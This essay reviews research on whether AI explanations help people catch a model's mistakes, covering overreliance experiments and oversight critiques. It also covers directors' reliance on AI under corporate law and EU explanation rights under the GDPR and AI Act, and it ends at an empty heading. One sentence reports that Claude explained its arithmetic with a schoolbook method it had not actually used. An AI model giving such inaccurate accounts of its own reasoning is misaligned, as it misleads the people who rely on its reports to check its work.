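Bansal and colleagues gave explanations a better chance to help by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a telling phrase. For the law school questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

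People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the benefit. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that most influenced its answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations chosen by a person did not significantly improve on the AI's own, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem.

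These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law school questions, an explanation tended to make people accept the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people corrected the AI's mistakes more often with an explanation than without. Most people found those mistakes easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to trust the AI less.

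An explanation may make people more likely to accept a recommendation even if it contains no information about that recommendation. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites an experiment in which people trusted an algorithm more when it came with explanations that had no basis in how it worked. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which people reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

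Reported trust is weaker evidence than actual decisions, and the people in the citation experiment were not experts. Still, if a bank introduced explanations and its officers then agreed with the model more often, it could not tell whether the content of the explanations had convinced them. It could find out by using test files and giving some officers explanations that belong to other applicants. If those officers agreed with the model just as often, they would not be using the content to check its recommendations.

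### Making people think, and making checks cheap

People may accept a recommendation that comes with an explanation because assessing the explanation takes more effort than forming a general impression that the AI is competent. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people engage with each case. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing.

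Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion immediately and 27% for those who had to choose, wait, or click first. These three requirements reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%.

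The obstacles therefore helped, but on these meals people would still have done much better without any AI. Across all meals, the obstacles made no real difference to how often people picked the right ingredient (57% of the time with them and 56% without), which suggests that they also led people to reject some good suggestions. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a bank that let its officers choose between such designs might end up with the less safe one. Every version of the AI came with an explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the explanations themselves did harm.

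Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how much effort it took to check an AI's recommendation. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI recommended one of four exits from a maze. Its accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

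The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes but not in small or medium ones. An exploratory analysis found that people also became more accurate in large mazes. These take a lot of work to solve, so following the path saves much more effort. Writing the path out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving the recommendation alone. In a test with 15 people, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each right answer also reduced overreliance.

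Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. If so, a loan officer with a long queue of files will check less, whatever explanations she gets. The written directions did not increase overreliance, which counts against the idea that explanations make people more trusting regardless of their content.

### An explanation as a way to verify the answer

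Fok and Weld explain these results by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify that the recommendation is correct. If an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. But if it labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may call the film terrible there.

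Even a weak AI can help if people can recognise its right answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies pictures correctly 80% of the time and an AI that does so only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. She accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise works alone:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

The person checking the recommendations is now right 82% of the time, more often than she or the AI would be alone. With an AI that is 84% accurate but gives explanations that reveal nothing, she might be right no more often than the AI alone.

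To support the proposal, Fok and Weld classify 29 tasks from earlier experiments. The explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five, including the mazes, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the pair also did better when the person saw just the AI's answer and confidence. The 21 tasks where the pair did not do better include one on lending. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known. A better test would be their prediction for mazes where people must find the exit with the shortest path. They expect that showing the path to the recommended exit will not help, but that showing the shortest paths to all the exits will.

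On this account, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than many researchers assume. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method, which it had not used. Anyone could still use that explanation to check the answer, but a complete list of the model's weights would not help them do so. Faithfulness still matters to a reviewer who wants to predict the model's next mistake, or who needs to know whether an applicant's race affected the result.

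The proposal is discouraging for lending, because nobody can verify today that an applicant will default next year, even with a list of the most important features. But the loan officer can verify some of what the recommendation depends on. If the explanation lists "low income" and links to the payslip, she can find a missing digit faster than she could assess the whole application. If it shows that the combination of low income and high credit use adds 20 points, a link to the repayment records of similar borrowers would let her check that too. Neither link would have revealed the hospital bill, which was in no record the model used.

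### Do doctors check a language model's sources?

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing short online tasks. Chanda and colleagues studied 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 medical questions. After each one, they saw the answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical texts and cites passages from them. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

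The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA.

| What the physician did | No passage seemed to support CORA | At least one passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Was wrong and adopted CORA's right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
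| Was right and resisted CORA's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The second row resembles the earlier pattern, since apparent support made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. This is especially worrying because the procedure already forced them to think by having them answer first, as in one of Buçinca's conditions, and read and rate every source. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that makes an answer correct. If so, citations would help reviewers only if checking them separated right answers from wrong ones, and an easy check that fails to do this may be worse than no check.

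The study can't establish that the citations caused the mistakes. Physicians who already doubted their own answers might have been more likely both to see support for CORA and to change their minds. The second row is also based on only 48 decisions, and no group saw CORA's answers without citations. CORA didn't write out reasons for its answers, so the results confirm the earlier pattern for sources but not for a language model's explanations of its own answers.

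There is much more evidence on people working with AI in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations (a unit based on how much performance usually varies) worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, adding a human reviewer will become harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as models improve.

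The same team has since built a system of AI agents that finds and analyses new experiments, and has applied it to generative AI, which includes language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

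Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This is the most favourable recent evidence for explanations, but it does not establish that they help people catch mistakes, because Dev would also improve if he deferred to a better model. In the comparison with the person or the model, whichever was better alone, there was a reported advantage from dividing up the work but not from explanations. Experiments with and without explanations may also differ in other ways. Online workers benefited less from AI than other participants, so the older experiments may understate what professionals can gain.

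### Can a reviewer make a faulty system acceptable?

Green draws a harsher conclusion from research of this kind. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about how public bodies use algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They have trouble telling good predictions from bad ones, and they often make matters worse when they override an algorithm. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

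According to some official guidance, decisions should count as automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. This test would catch Ann, but it would not distinguish Carla from Dev, and a reviewer could pass it by rejecting recommendations at random.

His second objection is that having a reviewer makes a faulty system look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had concerns about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing because judges could use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and courts have no reason to use scores that may not change any.

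A reviewer can also be blamed for other people's choices. Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief and the companies that supplied the system were responsible for its use, and he admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

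A defender of the Wisconsin court could reply that a score may add weight to other evidence without being enough by itself. The score would then change some sentences, but only where other evidence pointed the same way. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it requires judges to know how much weight they gave the score. Green cites evidence that algorithms change how people decide without the people noticing.

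Green's first objection is that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, but it was false for the large mazes, and a loan officer can check a payslip more easily than she can estimate a risk of default. Green also mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He leaves open how far better design could improve oversight, although he doubts that it could remove the problem. His argument is therefore strongest against rules that require a reviewer whether or not she can do the job.

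Green would keep reviewers, but he proposes that a public body should have to justify using an algorithm at all, present evidence that its reviewers improve the decisions, and get public approval before it starts. A bank could collect such evidence by adding test files with known mistakes, such as an income missing a digit, to its officers' ordinary work. It would have to count the good recommendations they rejected as well as the mistakes they caught, since an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every mistake. A board that considers only a few acquisitions a decade would find it much harder to test its directors this way.

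## Can a company director adopt a model's recommendation and give reasons for it?

Company law allows directors to take risks with shareholders' money, but they are expected to make the decisions themselves. Suppose the director votes to buy the competitor, as management's model recommended, and the deal loses money. If a shareholder sues her, the court will look more at how she and her colleagues decided on the purchase than at whether it was wise.

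### What the business judgment rule protects

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors' informed, good-faith decisions. Shareholders generally want boards to take some risks, and a judge looking back at a failed deal cannot easily tell which risks were sensible.

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to rebut this presumption. The law firm Akin Gump describes a recent case in which the presumption protected a board that had dismissed its chief executive, because the directors had acted in good faith and with a rational business purpose. But directors can lose the protection by preparing badly. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) cites *Smith v.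 Van Gorkom* (1985), where the court found a breach of duty because the directors had not prepared enough, not because of what they had decided.

Australia's business judgment rule is in section 180(2) of its Corporations Act. To rely on it as a defence, a director must make the judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest in the matter, and inform herself as far as she reasonably believes appropriate. She must also rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. This belief counts as rational unless no reasonable person in her position would hold it. On current authority, she has to prove that she meets these conditions. If she can't, she loses the defence, but that alone does not establish that she was careless.

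German law protects a director who can prove that she could reasonably believe she was acting on appropriate information and in the company's interests. According to *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024), German courts set a very high standard for how much information a board must collect, and scholars have criticised the courts for undermining this protection.

### Relying on people

Directors can't check everything themselves, so the law also lets them rely on others under certain conditions. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or committees. If the report comes from an outsider, the directors must also reasonably believe that its subject is within that person's expert competence, and the person must have been selected with reasonable care.

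Section 189 of the Australian Act covers similar advisers and presumes that a director's reliance on them was reasonable. The presumption applies only if she acted in good faith and independently assessed the advice, using what she knows about the company.

Germany has no such statute, but its Federal Court of Justice set a standard in the *Ision* case of 2011. A company's executive board had raised capital using a plan suggested by a member of its supervisory board, whose law firm was working on the transaction. The plan turned out to be illegal. The executives said they had relied on him and his firm in good faith, but the court held that they should have checked whether the advice was plausible. Langenbucher describes this check as directors comparing the advice with their own market knowledge and experience. *Ision* concerned legal advice, but she expects German judges to ask for the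 same check on an expert's prediction.

These rules assume the adviser is a person who can answer questions. Langenbucher imagines a model that predicts how well a company's initial public offering will sell, partly from the chief executive's looks. A director could ask a human analyst why looks should matter and judge the answer, but the model's prediction may rest only on a correlation. An explainable model would give the director a list of variables and weights, but this would not help if the variables looked sensible and the mistake was in the training data. A language model would generate an answer to her question, though that answer might not describe what had produced the recommendation.

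### Bell's test: is there an arguable reasoning process?

In a lecture in May 2026, Chief Justice Bell made only general observations about how the Australian rules apply to AI.

Bell writes that directors may delegate their powers to a committee, an employee or "any other person", but cannot delegate a decision to an AI system, because it is not a person under the Act. They can delegate to an employee who uses AI, but they remain responsible for what the employee does unless they believed on reasonable grounds that the employee was reliable and competent. Bell asks whether the employee must be competent at the task, at using AI, or both.

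Section 189 raises a similar problem, because the expert it refers to must also be a person. Even when a human expert passes on a model's output, the director has to assess it independently. This requirement prompted Bell's question about advice whose reasoning nobody can know.

For the business judgment rule, Bell relies on a 2018 judgment in a case brought by United Petroleum. The judge said that a director's belief is rational if it rests on reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is convincing, but not if "there was no arguable reasoning process to support it". Bell adds, citing the legal scholar Andrew Godwin, that the rationality must be the director's own. A model's calculation therefore cannot supply it. Another judgment requires a conscious decision, and Bell thinks that a director who blindly adopts a recommendation is unlikely to have made one. He concludes that it "must be extremely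 doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could use the defence.

The word "simply" is important, because the test is not demanding. Suppose the director reasons that the model's past sales forecasts were accurate, that it now forecasts growth in the competitor's sales, and that the price is low if those sales do grow. A judge might find every step weak, but this is an arguable reasoning process. Bell's doubt is about a director who has only the word "buy". It is less clear whether a director would pass the test by arguing only that the model is usually right.

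Australian courts have not settled this question. In March 2026, Justice Lee of the Federal Court became the first Australian judge to reflect on directors' use of AI in a judgment, *ASIC v Bekier*. The case concerned the former board and executives of Star Entertainment, whose directors had complained about the volume of their board papers. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) reports that he said technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". Another firm, Maddocks, describes this as general guidance and says no specific legal rules govern directors' use of AI to deal with board papers.

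### Owning a decision

Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, accepts opaque models more readily. She argues that the law expects directors to own their decisions and in return trusts them to make business judgments. In her view, a board that uses a model nobody can explain keeps its authority if the model's result is one element of a decision the board makes itself. Some scholars disagree, and she replies that few directors know how a search engine or a pocket calculator produces its results either. A board would give up its authority if it committed itself to following the model whatever it recommended.

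Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, gave an algorithm called Vital a place on its board as an observer in 2014. Vital had no vote, but according to the firm's managing director, the board agreed to make only investments that Vital supported. Bell finds this apparent veto hard to reconcile with a board's duty to decide collectively.

Langenbucher's main example is a drug company deciding whether to invest in research based on protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system. The board needs to know how reliable the predictions are, whether scientists can test them, and what testing would cost. It can then treat the remaining uncertainty like any other business risk, and has little use for an explanation of how AlphaFold made the predictions. This argument is convincing for AlphaFold, partly because a laboratory can test a structure before the company spends most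 of the money. A board can't test an acquisition first, so it has more need of reasons beforehand.

Langenbucher expects courts to look more closely at a board's decision when the board relies heavily on outside help or when the law leaves it little discretion. An acquisition that rests mainly on a model's prediction would fall in between, since the board has wide discretion but has contributed little of its own. She leaves some cases open, and asks in her 2024 essay whether directors own a decision if they feel uneasy about a board candidate but appoint him because they are convinced that the AI judges better.

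Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, ask why courts should defer to directors at all when the directors have relied heavily on a model. The usual justification is that directors know the business and make the decision themselves. Montagnani and Passador conclude that deference is defensible only if models assist human judgment and do not replace it. A Delaware court has faulted directors for relying on financial advisers with conflicts of interest without questioning them, and Montagnani and Passador compare models to such advisers. A model from an outside supplier may also serve aims that differ from the company's.

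Passador and Montagnani say that they are reinterpreting existing duties, although their shorter summary for an Oxford law blog, *Fiduciary Duties and the Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the AI Act*, describes "two novel fiduciary duties". They also write in the summary that there is no basis for deference if directors cannot explain how a decision was reached.

That standard seems too strict, because the business judgment rule already protects decisions based partly on intuition, which directors often cannot explain. So opacity alone can't be the objection to a model. A better objection is that the shareholders elected the director, with her experience and intuition, not the model. Langenbucher makes this point about any substitute for the board, even one that would make better decisions.

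### Is the danger exaggerated?

Directors may face little legal risk in practice. In *Bekier*, the Australian regulator ASIC lost its case against Star's non-executive directors. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, the directors were entitled to rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to report serious risks, and neither did. Some of the relevant information was in the board's papers, though sometimes only in an appendix.

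Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI does not change Delaware's standard for failures of oversight. A shareholder must still show bad faith, such as a conscious disregard of warnings, and directors do not have to understand how a model works. Section 141(e) protects informed reliance on competent experts but not blind reliance. Matera expects AI mainly to change the evidence, giving more weight to minutes and to records of how the company tested its systems.

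These are good reasons to doubt that courts will hold many directors liable. But they mostly concern problems that management should have reported to the board. A large acquisition is the board's own decision, and Justice Lee also said that directors cannot rely on management's advice instead of giving their own attention to an important matter within the board's responsibilities.

A director might also face legal trouble for refusing to use a model. Helleringer and Möslein argue that as AI becomes cheaper and more accurate, courts may no longer regard a decision made without it as reasonably informed. Montagnani and Passador suggest that failing to adopt such tools may become a breach of duty. Bell accepts that directors may increasingly benefit from asking whether they have consulted suitable AI programs, especially when a decision depends on a lot of data. But he thinks requiring boards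 to consult everything AI could find may go too far, since they often have to decide quickly and need only enough reliable information.

Any duty to consult a model should depend on evidence that the model helps with the decision in question. Helleringer and Möslein themselves say that predictions are of little use when there are no relevant data, for example after an unprecedented political crisis. A board that had to consult a model could still reject its recommendation, but would have to be able to say why. Montagnani and Passador want boards to record such disagreements.

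### Reasons for trusting and reasons for deciding

A director might decide to buy a competitor because its customers rarely leave, so its income should survive the takeover. If a model made that forecast, its good record of predicting which customers leave is a reason to trust it, and the director can then give the forecast as her reason for buying. But if the model gives her only a recommendation to buy, she can't use its record to explain what makes this company worth the price.

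Suppose a model recommends buying a competitor, and the director then hears that the competitor's founder plans to leave. She could ask a human adviser whether he knew this and whether it changes his advice, but she can't find out either from a model's record. If the model has an input for changes in management, her staff can alter it and run the model again. Otherwise she has to judge for herself how much the founder matters, and she can do this only if she knows the case for buying.

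A track record can replace an expert's answers when the model has made many similar predictions, someone has checked them against what happened, and the new case resembles the old ones. A forecast of how many customers will cancel their contracts may meet these conditions. A recommendation to buy a company seldom will. Suppose a supplier reports that its model correctly predicted whether 8 of 10 past acquisitions would succeed. Someone who tossed a coin for each deal would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result looks impressive. But if the supplier had tried 20 worthless models and reported only the best, the chance of at least one such result would be:

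1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

The board should therefore ask how many models the supplier tried, and whether this one made its predictions before the results were known. It could also hire an independent expert to examine the model. The directors would then rely on a person, as section 141(e) and section 189 require, but only for the opinion that the model is reliable. They would still need reasons to buy the company.

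### Three sets of minutes for one acquisition

Suppose the competitor would cost $200 million. Management's model values it at $240 million and recommends buying it, and the board approves. Minutes need only give the key points of the discussion and the broad reasons for the decision, but they may be the best evidence of how the board decided. Suppose there are three versions of these minutes.

The shortest says: "The model advised the purchase, and the board approved it."

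In another version, the directors vote without discussing reasons. Afterwards, the company secretary asks a language model to write some. The minutes record that the board was impressed by the competitor's products, its managers and the attractive price.

The fullest version describes work done before the vote. An independent analyst had tested the model's forecasts on earlier takeovers, and management had told the board how it used the model and what it had checked. The directors asked which assumption mattered most. The $240 million valuation was based on 90% of the competitor's customers staying. When staff ran the model again, each percentage point below that reduced the value by $3 million, so the purchase would lose money if fewer than about 77% stayed. In the company's own two earlier takeovers, 85% and 82% had stayed. At 82%, the value would be 240 − 8 × 3 = $216 million, still more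 than the price. The finance department reached a similar figure from the competitor's accounts without using the model. The directors also wanted the competitor's warehouses, which would take three years to build.

No court in Delaware, Australia or Germany appears to have decided whether directors may rely on a model as they would on an expert. The table shows how the existing rules would apply.

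| What the minutes contain | Delaware | Australia | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model advised it" | The presumption still favours the directors, but a shareholder could use the minutes to argue that they were uninformed | No sign of the directors' own reasoning or of an independent assessment, so both defences are doubtful | Little to help the directors prove that they had appropriate information or checked the advice |
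| Reasons that a language model wrote after the vote | No evidence of what the board knew when it voted, and possible evidence of bad faith | No evidence of what the directors believed or why | No evidence of a plausibility check before the vote |
| Tests and commercial grounds from before the vote | Strong evidence of an informed decision | An arguable reasoning process, even if a judge finds it unconvincing | Good evidence of appropriate information and a plausibility check |

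With the shortest minutes, much would depend on who presented the recommendation. If the chief financial officer had examined the valuation and told the board she agreed with it, the directors could say they relied on an officer's report, which section 141(e) covers. If she had only forwarded the output, a court would have to decide whether it counted as her report. Australian directors would have a further problem, because section 189 requires them to make their own assessment.

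The rules in all three places concern what the directors knew and believed when they decided. The reasons written afterwards played no part in that, even if they are all true and the competitor has excellent products that help to justify the purchase. Montagnani and Passador also say that later rationalisations are not enough to justify deference. It would be different if the language model had summarised a real discussion and the directors had corrected its draft. If the company had not yet signed the contract, the board could also discuss the new reasons and vote again.

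A Delaware case shows the risk of relying on reasons given after a decision. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's games sold well. When a new game seemed likely to trigger the extra payment, Krafton's chief executive asked a chatbot to help him plan a takeover of the studio. Krafton then dismissed three of the studio's leaders, saying the game was not ready. After the former shareholders' representative sued, Krafton gave different reasons, including that the leaders had downloaded company data. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, found that the new reasons were pretexts.

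The case concerned a contract allowing dismissal only for cause, so it does not settle what directors may do with AI, although Fortune (2026) reports that Will expected executives to use independent human judgment. It does show that chatbot records can be used as evidence in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026), the chief executive's sessions helped to prove that his stated grounds were not the real ones. Bell expects regulators and shareholders to seek directors' AI records in future disputes and use them in cross-examination. If the company secretary's request for reasons was dated after the vote, it could discredit the minutes and the directors who approved them.

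The fullest minutes would probably protect the directors even if half of the customers left and the company lost a lot of money. The directors had a reason to expect at least 82% to stay, and the business judgment rule allows them to be wrong. The minutes would protect them less if they also recorded a warning that nobody had followed up, such as the analyst's finding that the model was unreliable for companies of this size.

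Even these minutes don't address whether the purchase is legal, which the business judgment rule does not cover. Buying a competitor may break competition law, and a board can't weigh that against the profit as it would a business risk. In *Ision*, the German court held that directors bear the risk of misunderstanding the law, even if they are not lawyers. The board would need legal advice from a person it could question, and the minutes should record what it asked.

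## What explanation does the law require?

Company law mainly protects the company and its shareholders. A refused loan applicant has to rely on other rules, chiefly data protection and consumer credit law, and his rights depend on where he lives. In the European Union he can ask how the bank used his data to reach its result, and in the United States he can ask for the main reasons it refused him.

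### When European law applies

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 covers the applicant whom the bank's software refused.

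A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 does not mention an explanation. The preamble does, but a preamble does not create rights on its own. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, at least when a decision falls under Article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this phrase meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

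Regulators and courts have also had to decide what "solely" means in Article 22, since a company could ask an employee to approve whatever the software recommended. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities that require human involvement to be more than "a token review". In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank's decisions may therefore still fall under Article 22 if a loan officer reviews them but accepts every recommendation.

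### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, which found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved in the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

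The company had told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. That decision became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act because it considered that the company had done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK then sued again.

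The Vienna court that heard the new case noticed that the explanation given to CK was apparently untrue, which was a bigger problem than its vagueness. The information she had received, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the operator had used an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The court appointed an expert, who said that the company should disclose at least four things:

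- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to give CK a list of scores that it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that these disclosures were true. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

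### What the company must explain

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It added that the complexity of a company's calculations does not excuse it from this duty.

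A company can't satisfy the duty by simply handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A printout of a large network's weights would therefore fail, however faithful it was. The loan formula is a harder case because it has only five numbers and many applicants could follow it. The table listing the bank's decision for each of the eight kinds of applicant would probably be a safer choice.

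The court suggested another form of explanation, which resembles a counterfactual. It said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the loan applicant, such a letter might read:

> We estimated your risk of default at 55%, and we lend only when the risk is 30% or lower. Removing either the mark for low income or the mark for high credit use would have lowered our estimate to 25%, and we would have approved the loan.

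This letter mentions both changes, but the court gave this form of explanation only as an example and did not say how many changes a company must mention.

The words "actually applied" may matter more than the example. They require a faithful explanation, so a bank takes a risk if it describes a simpler model that imitates the real one, because the imitation may use features that the real model ignores, as in the dispute over COMPAS and race. In CK's case, the court held that the company must explain any difference between the real assessment and the favourable result it had sent her.

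The court described the necessary level of detail in slightly different ways. One passage of the judgment says that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. It is not binding, but it fits the rest of the judgment better, since a list of data would not explain any procedure or principles.

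The court did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a right to check the explanation against other people's scores. It treated checking her own data as a separate right, under the opening words of Article 15. The applicant whose income is missing a digit can therefore ask for his record and find the mistake, even if the bank's explanation mentions only his credit use.

The judgment also does not require the company to justify its method. The applicant could learn that the combination of low income and high credit use adds 20 points, but the bank would not have to show him evidence that people with both default that much more often. In the terms used earlier, he has a right to an intelligible account of the cause, and only indirectly to a justifying reason.

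### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been trade secrecy. An Austrian statute supported this defence by generally denying people access to information that would compromise a company's business secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion, since the competing interests have to be weighed in each case.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. CK might never see the formula, but an independent body could examine it on her behalf, and could perhaps compare the explanation with the company's records. This is a sensible compromise for people who couldn't have interpreted the formula anyway, although nobody checks an explanation unless somebody complains.

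Other courts have since ordered companies to explain their scores. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the required information. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

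### The AI Act and decisions that people make

If a loan officer really weighs an applicant's case herself, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and the applicant loses his clearest claim to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It covers decisions that a company or public body bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and he must consider that it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights.

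He can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The right is broader in one respect than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet*, because the "main elements of the decision" should include whatever the loan officer added to the model's recommendation. Her account of those elements may be wrong in the same ways as anyone's report of their own reasons.

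It is less clear when the applicant can use this right, but Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed part of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It moved the main rules on high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in another chapter, and the amendment did not change it. The amended list of dates, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, makes no exception for Article 86.

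However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody yet has a right to an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed companies' technical duties, not the rights of the people affected, and that Annex III already identifies the systems concerned. The bank's argument seems to fit the wording of the law better, but a court would have to decide.

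A transitional rule could exempt some systems indefinitely. Under Article 111 as amended, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant starting date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt a credit model that a private bank introduced in 2027 from Article 86 until the bank significantly changed its design. Much would depend on whether retraining the model on new data counted as a significant change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the designs stay the same.

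### The fine against Uber

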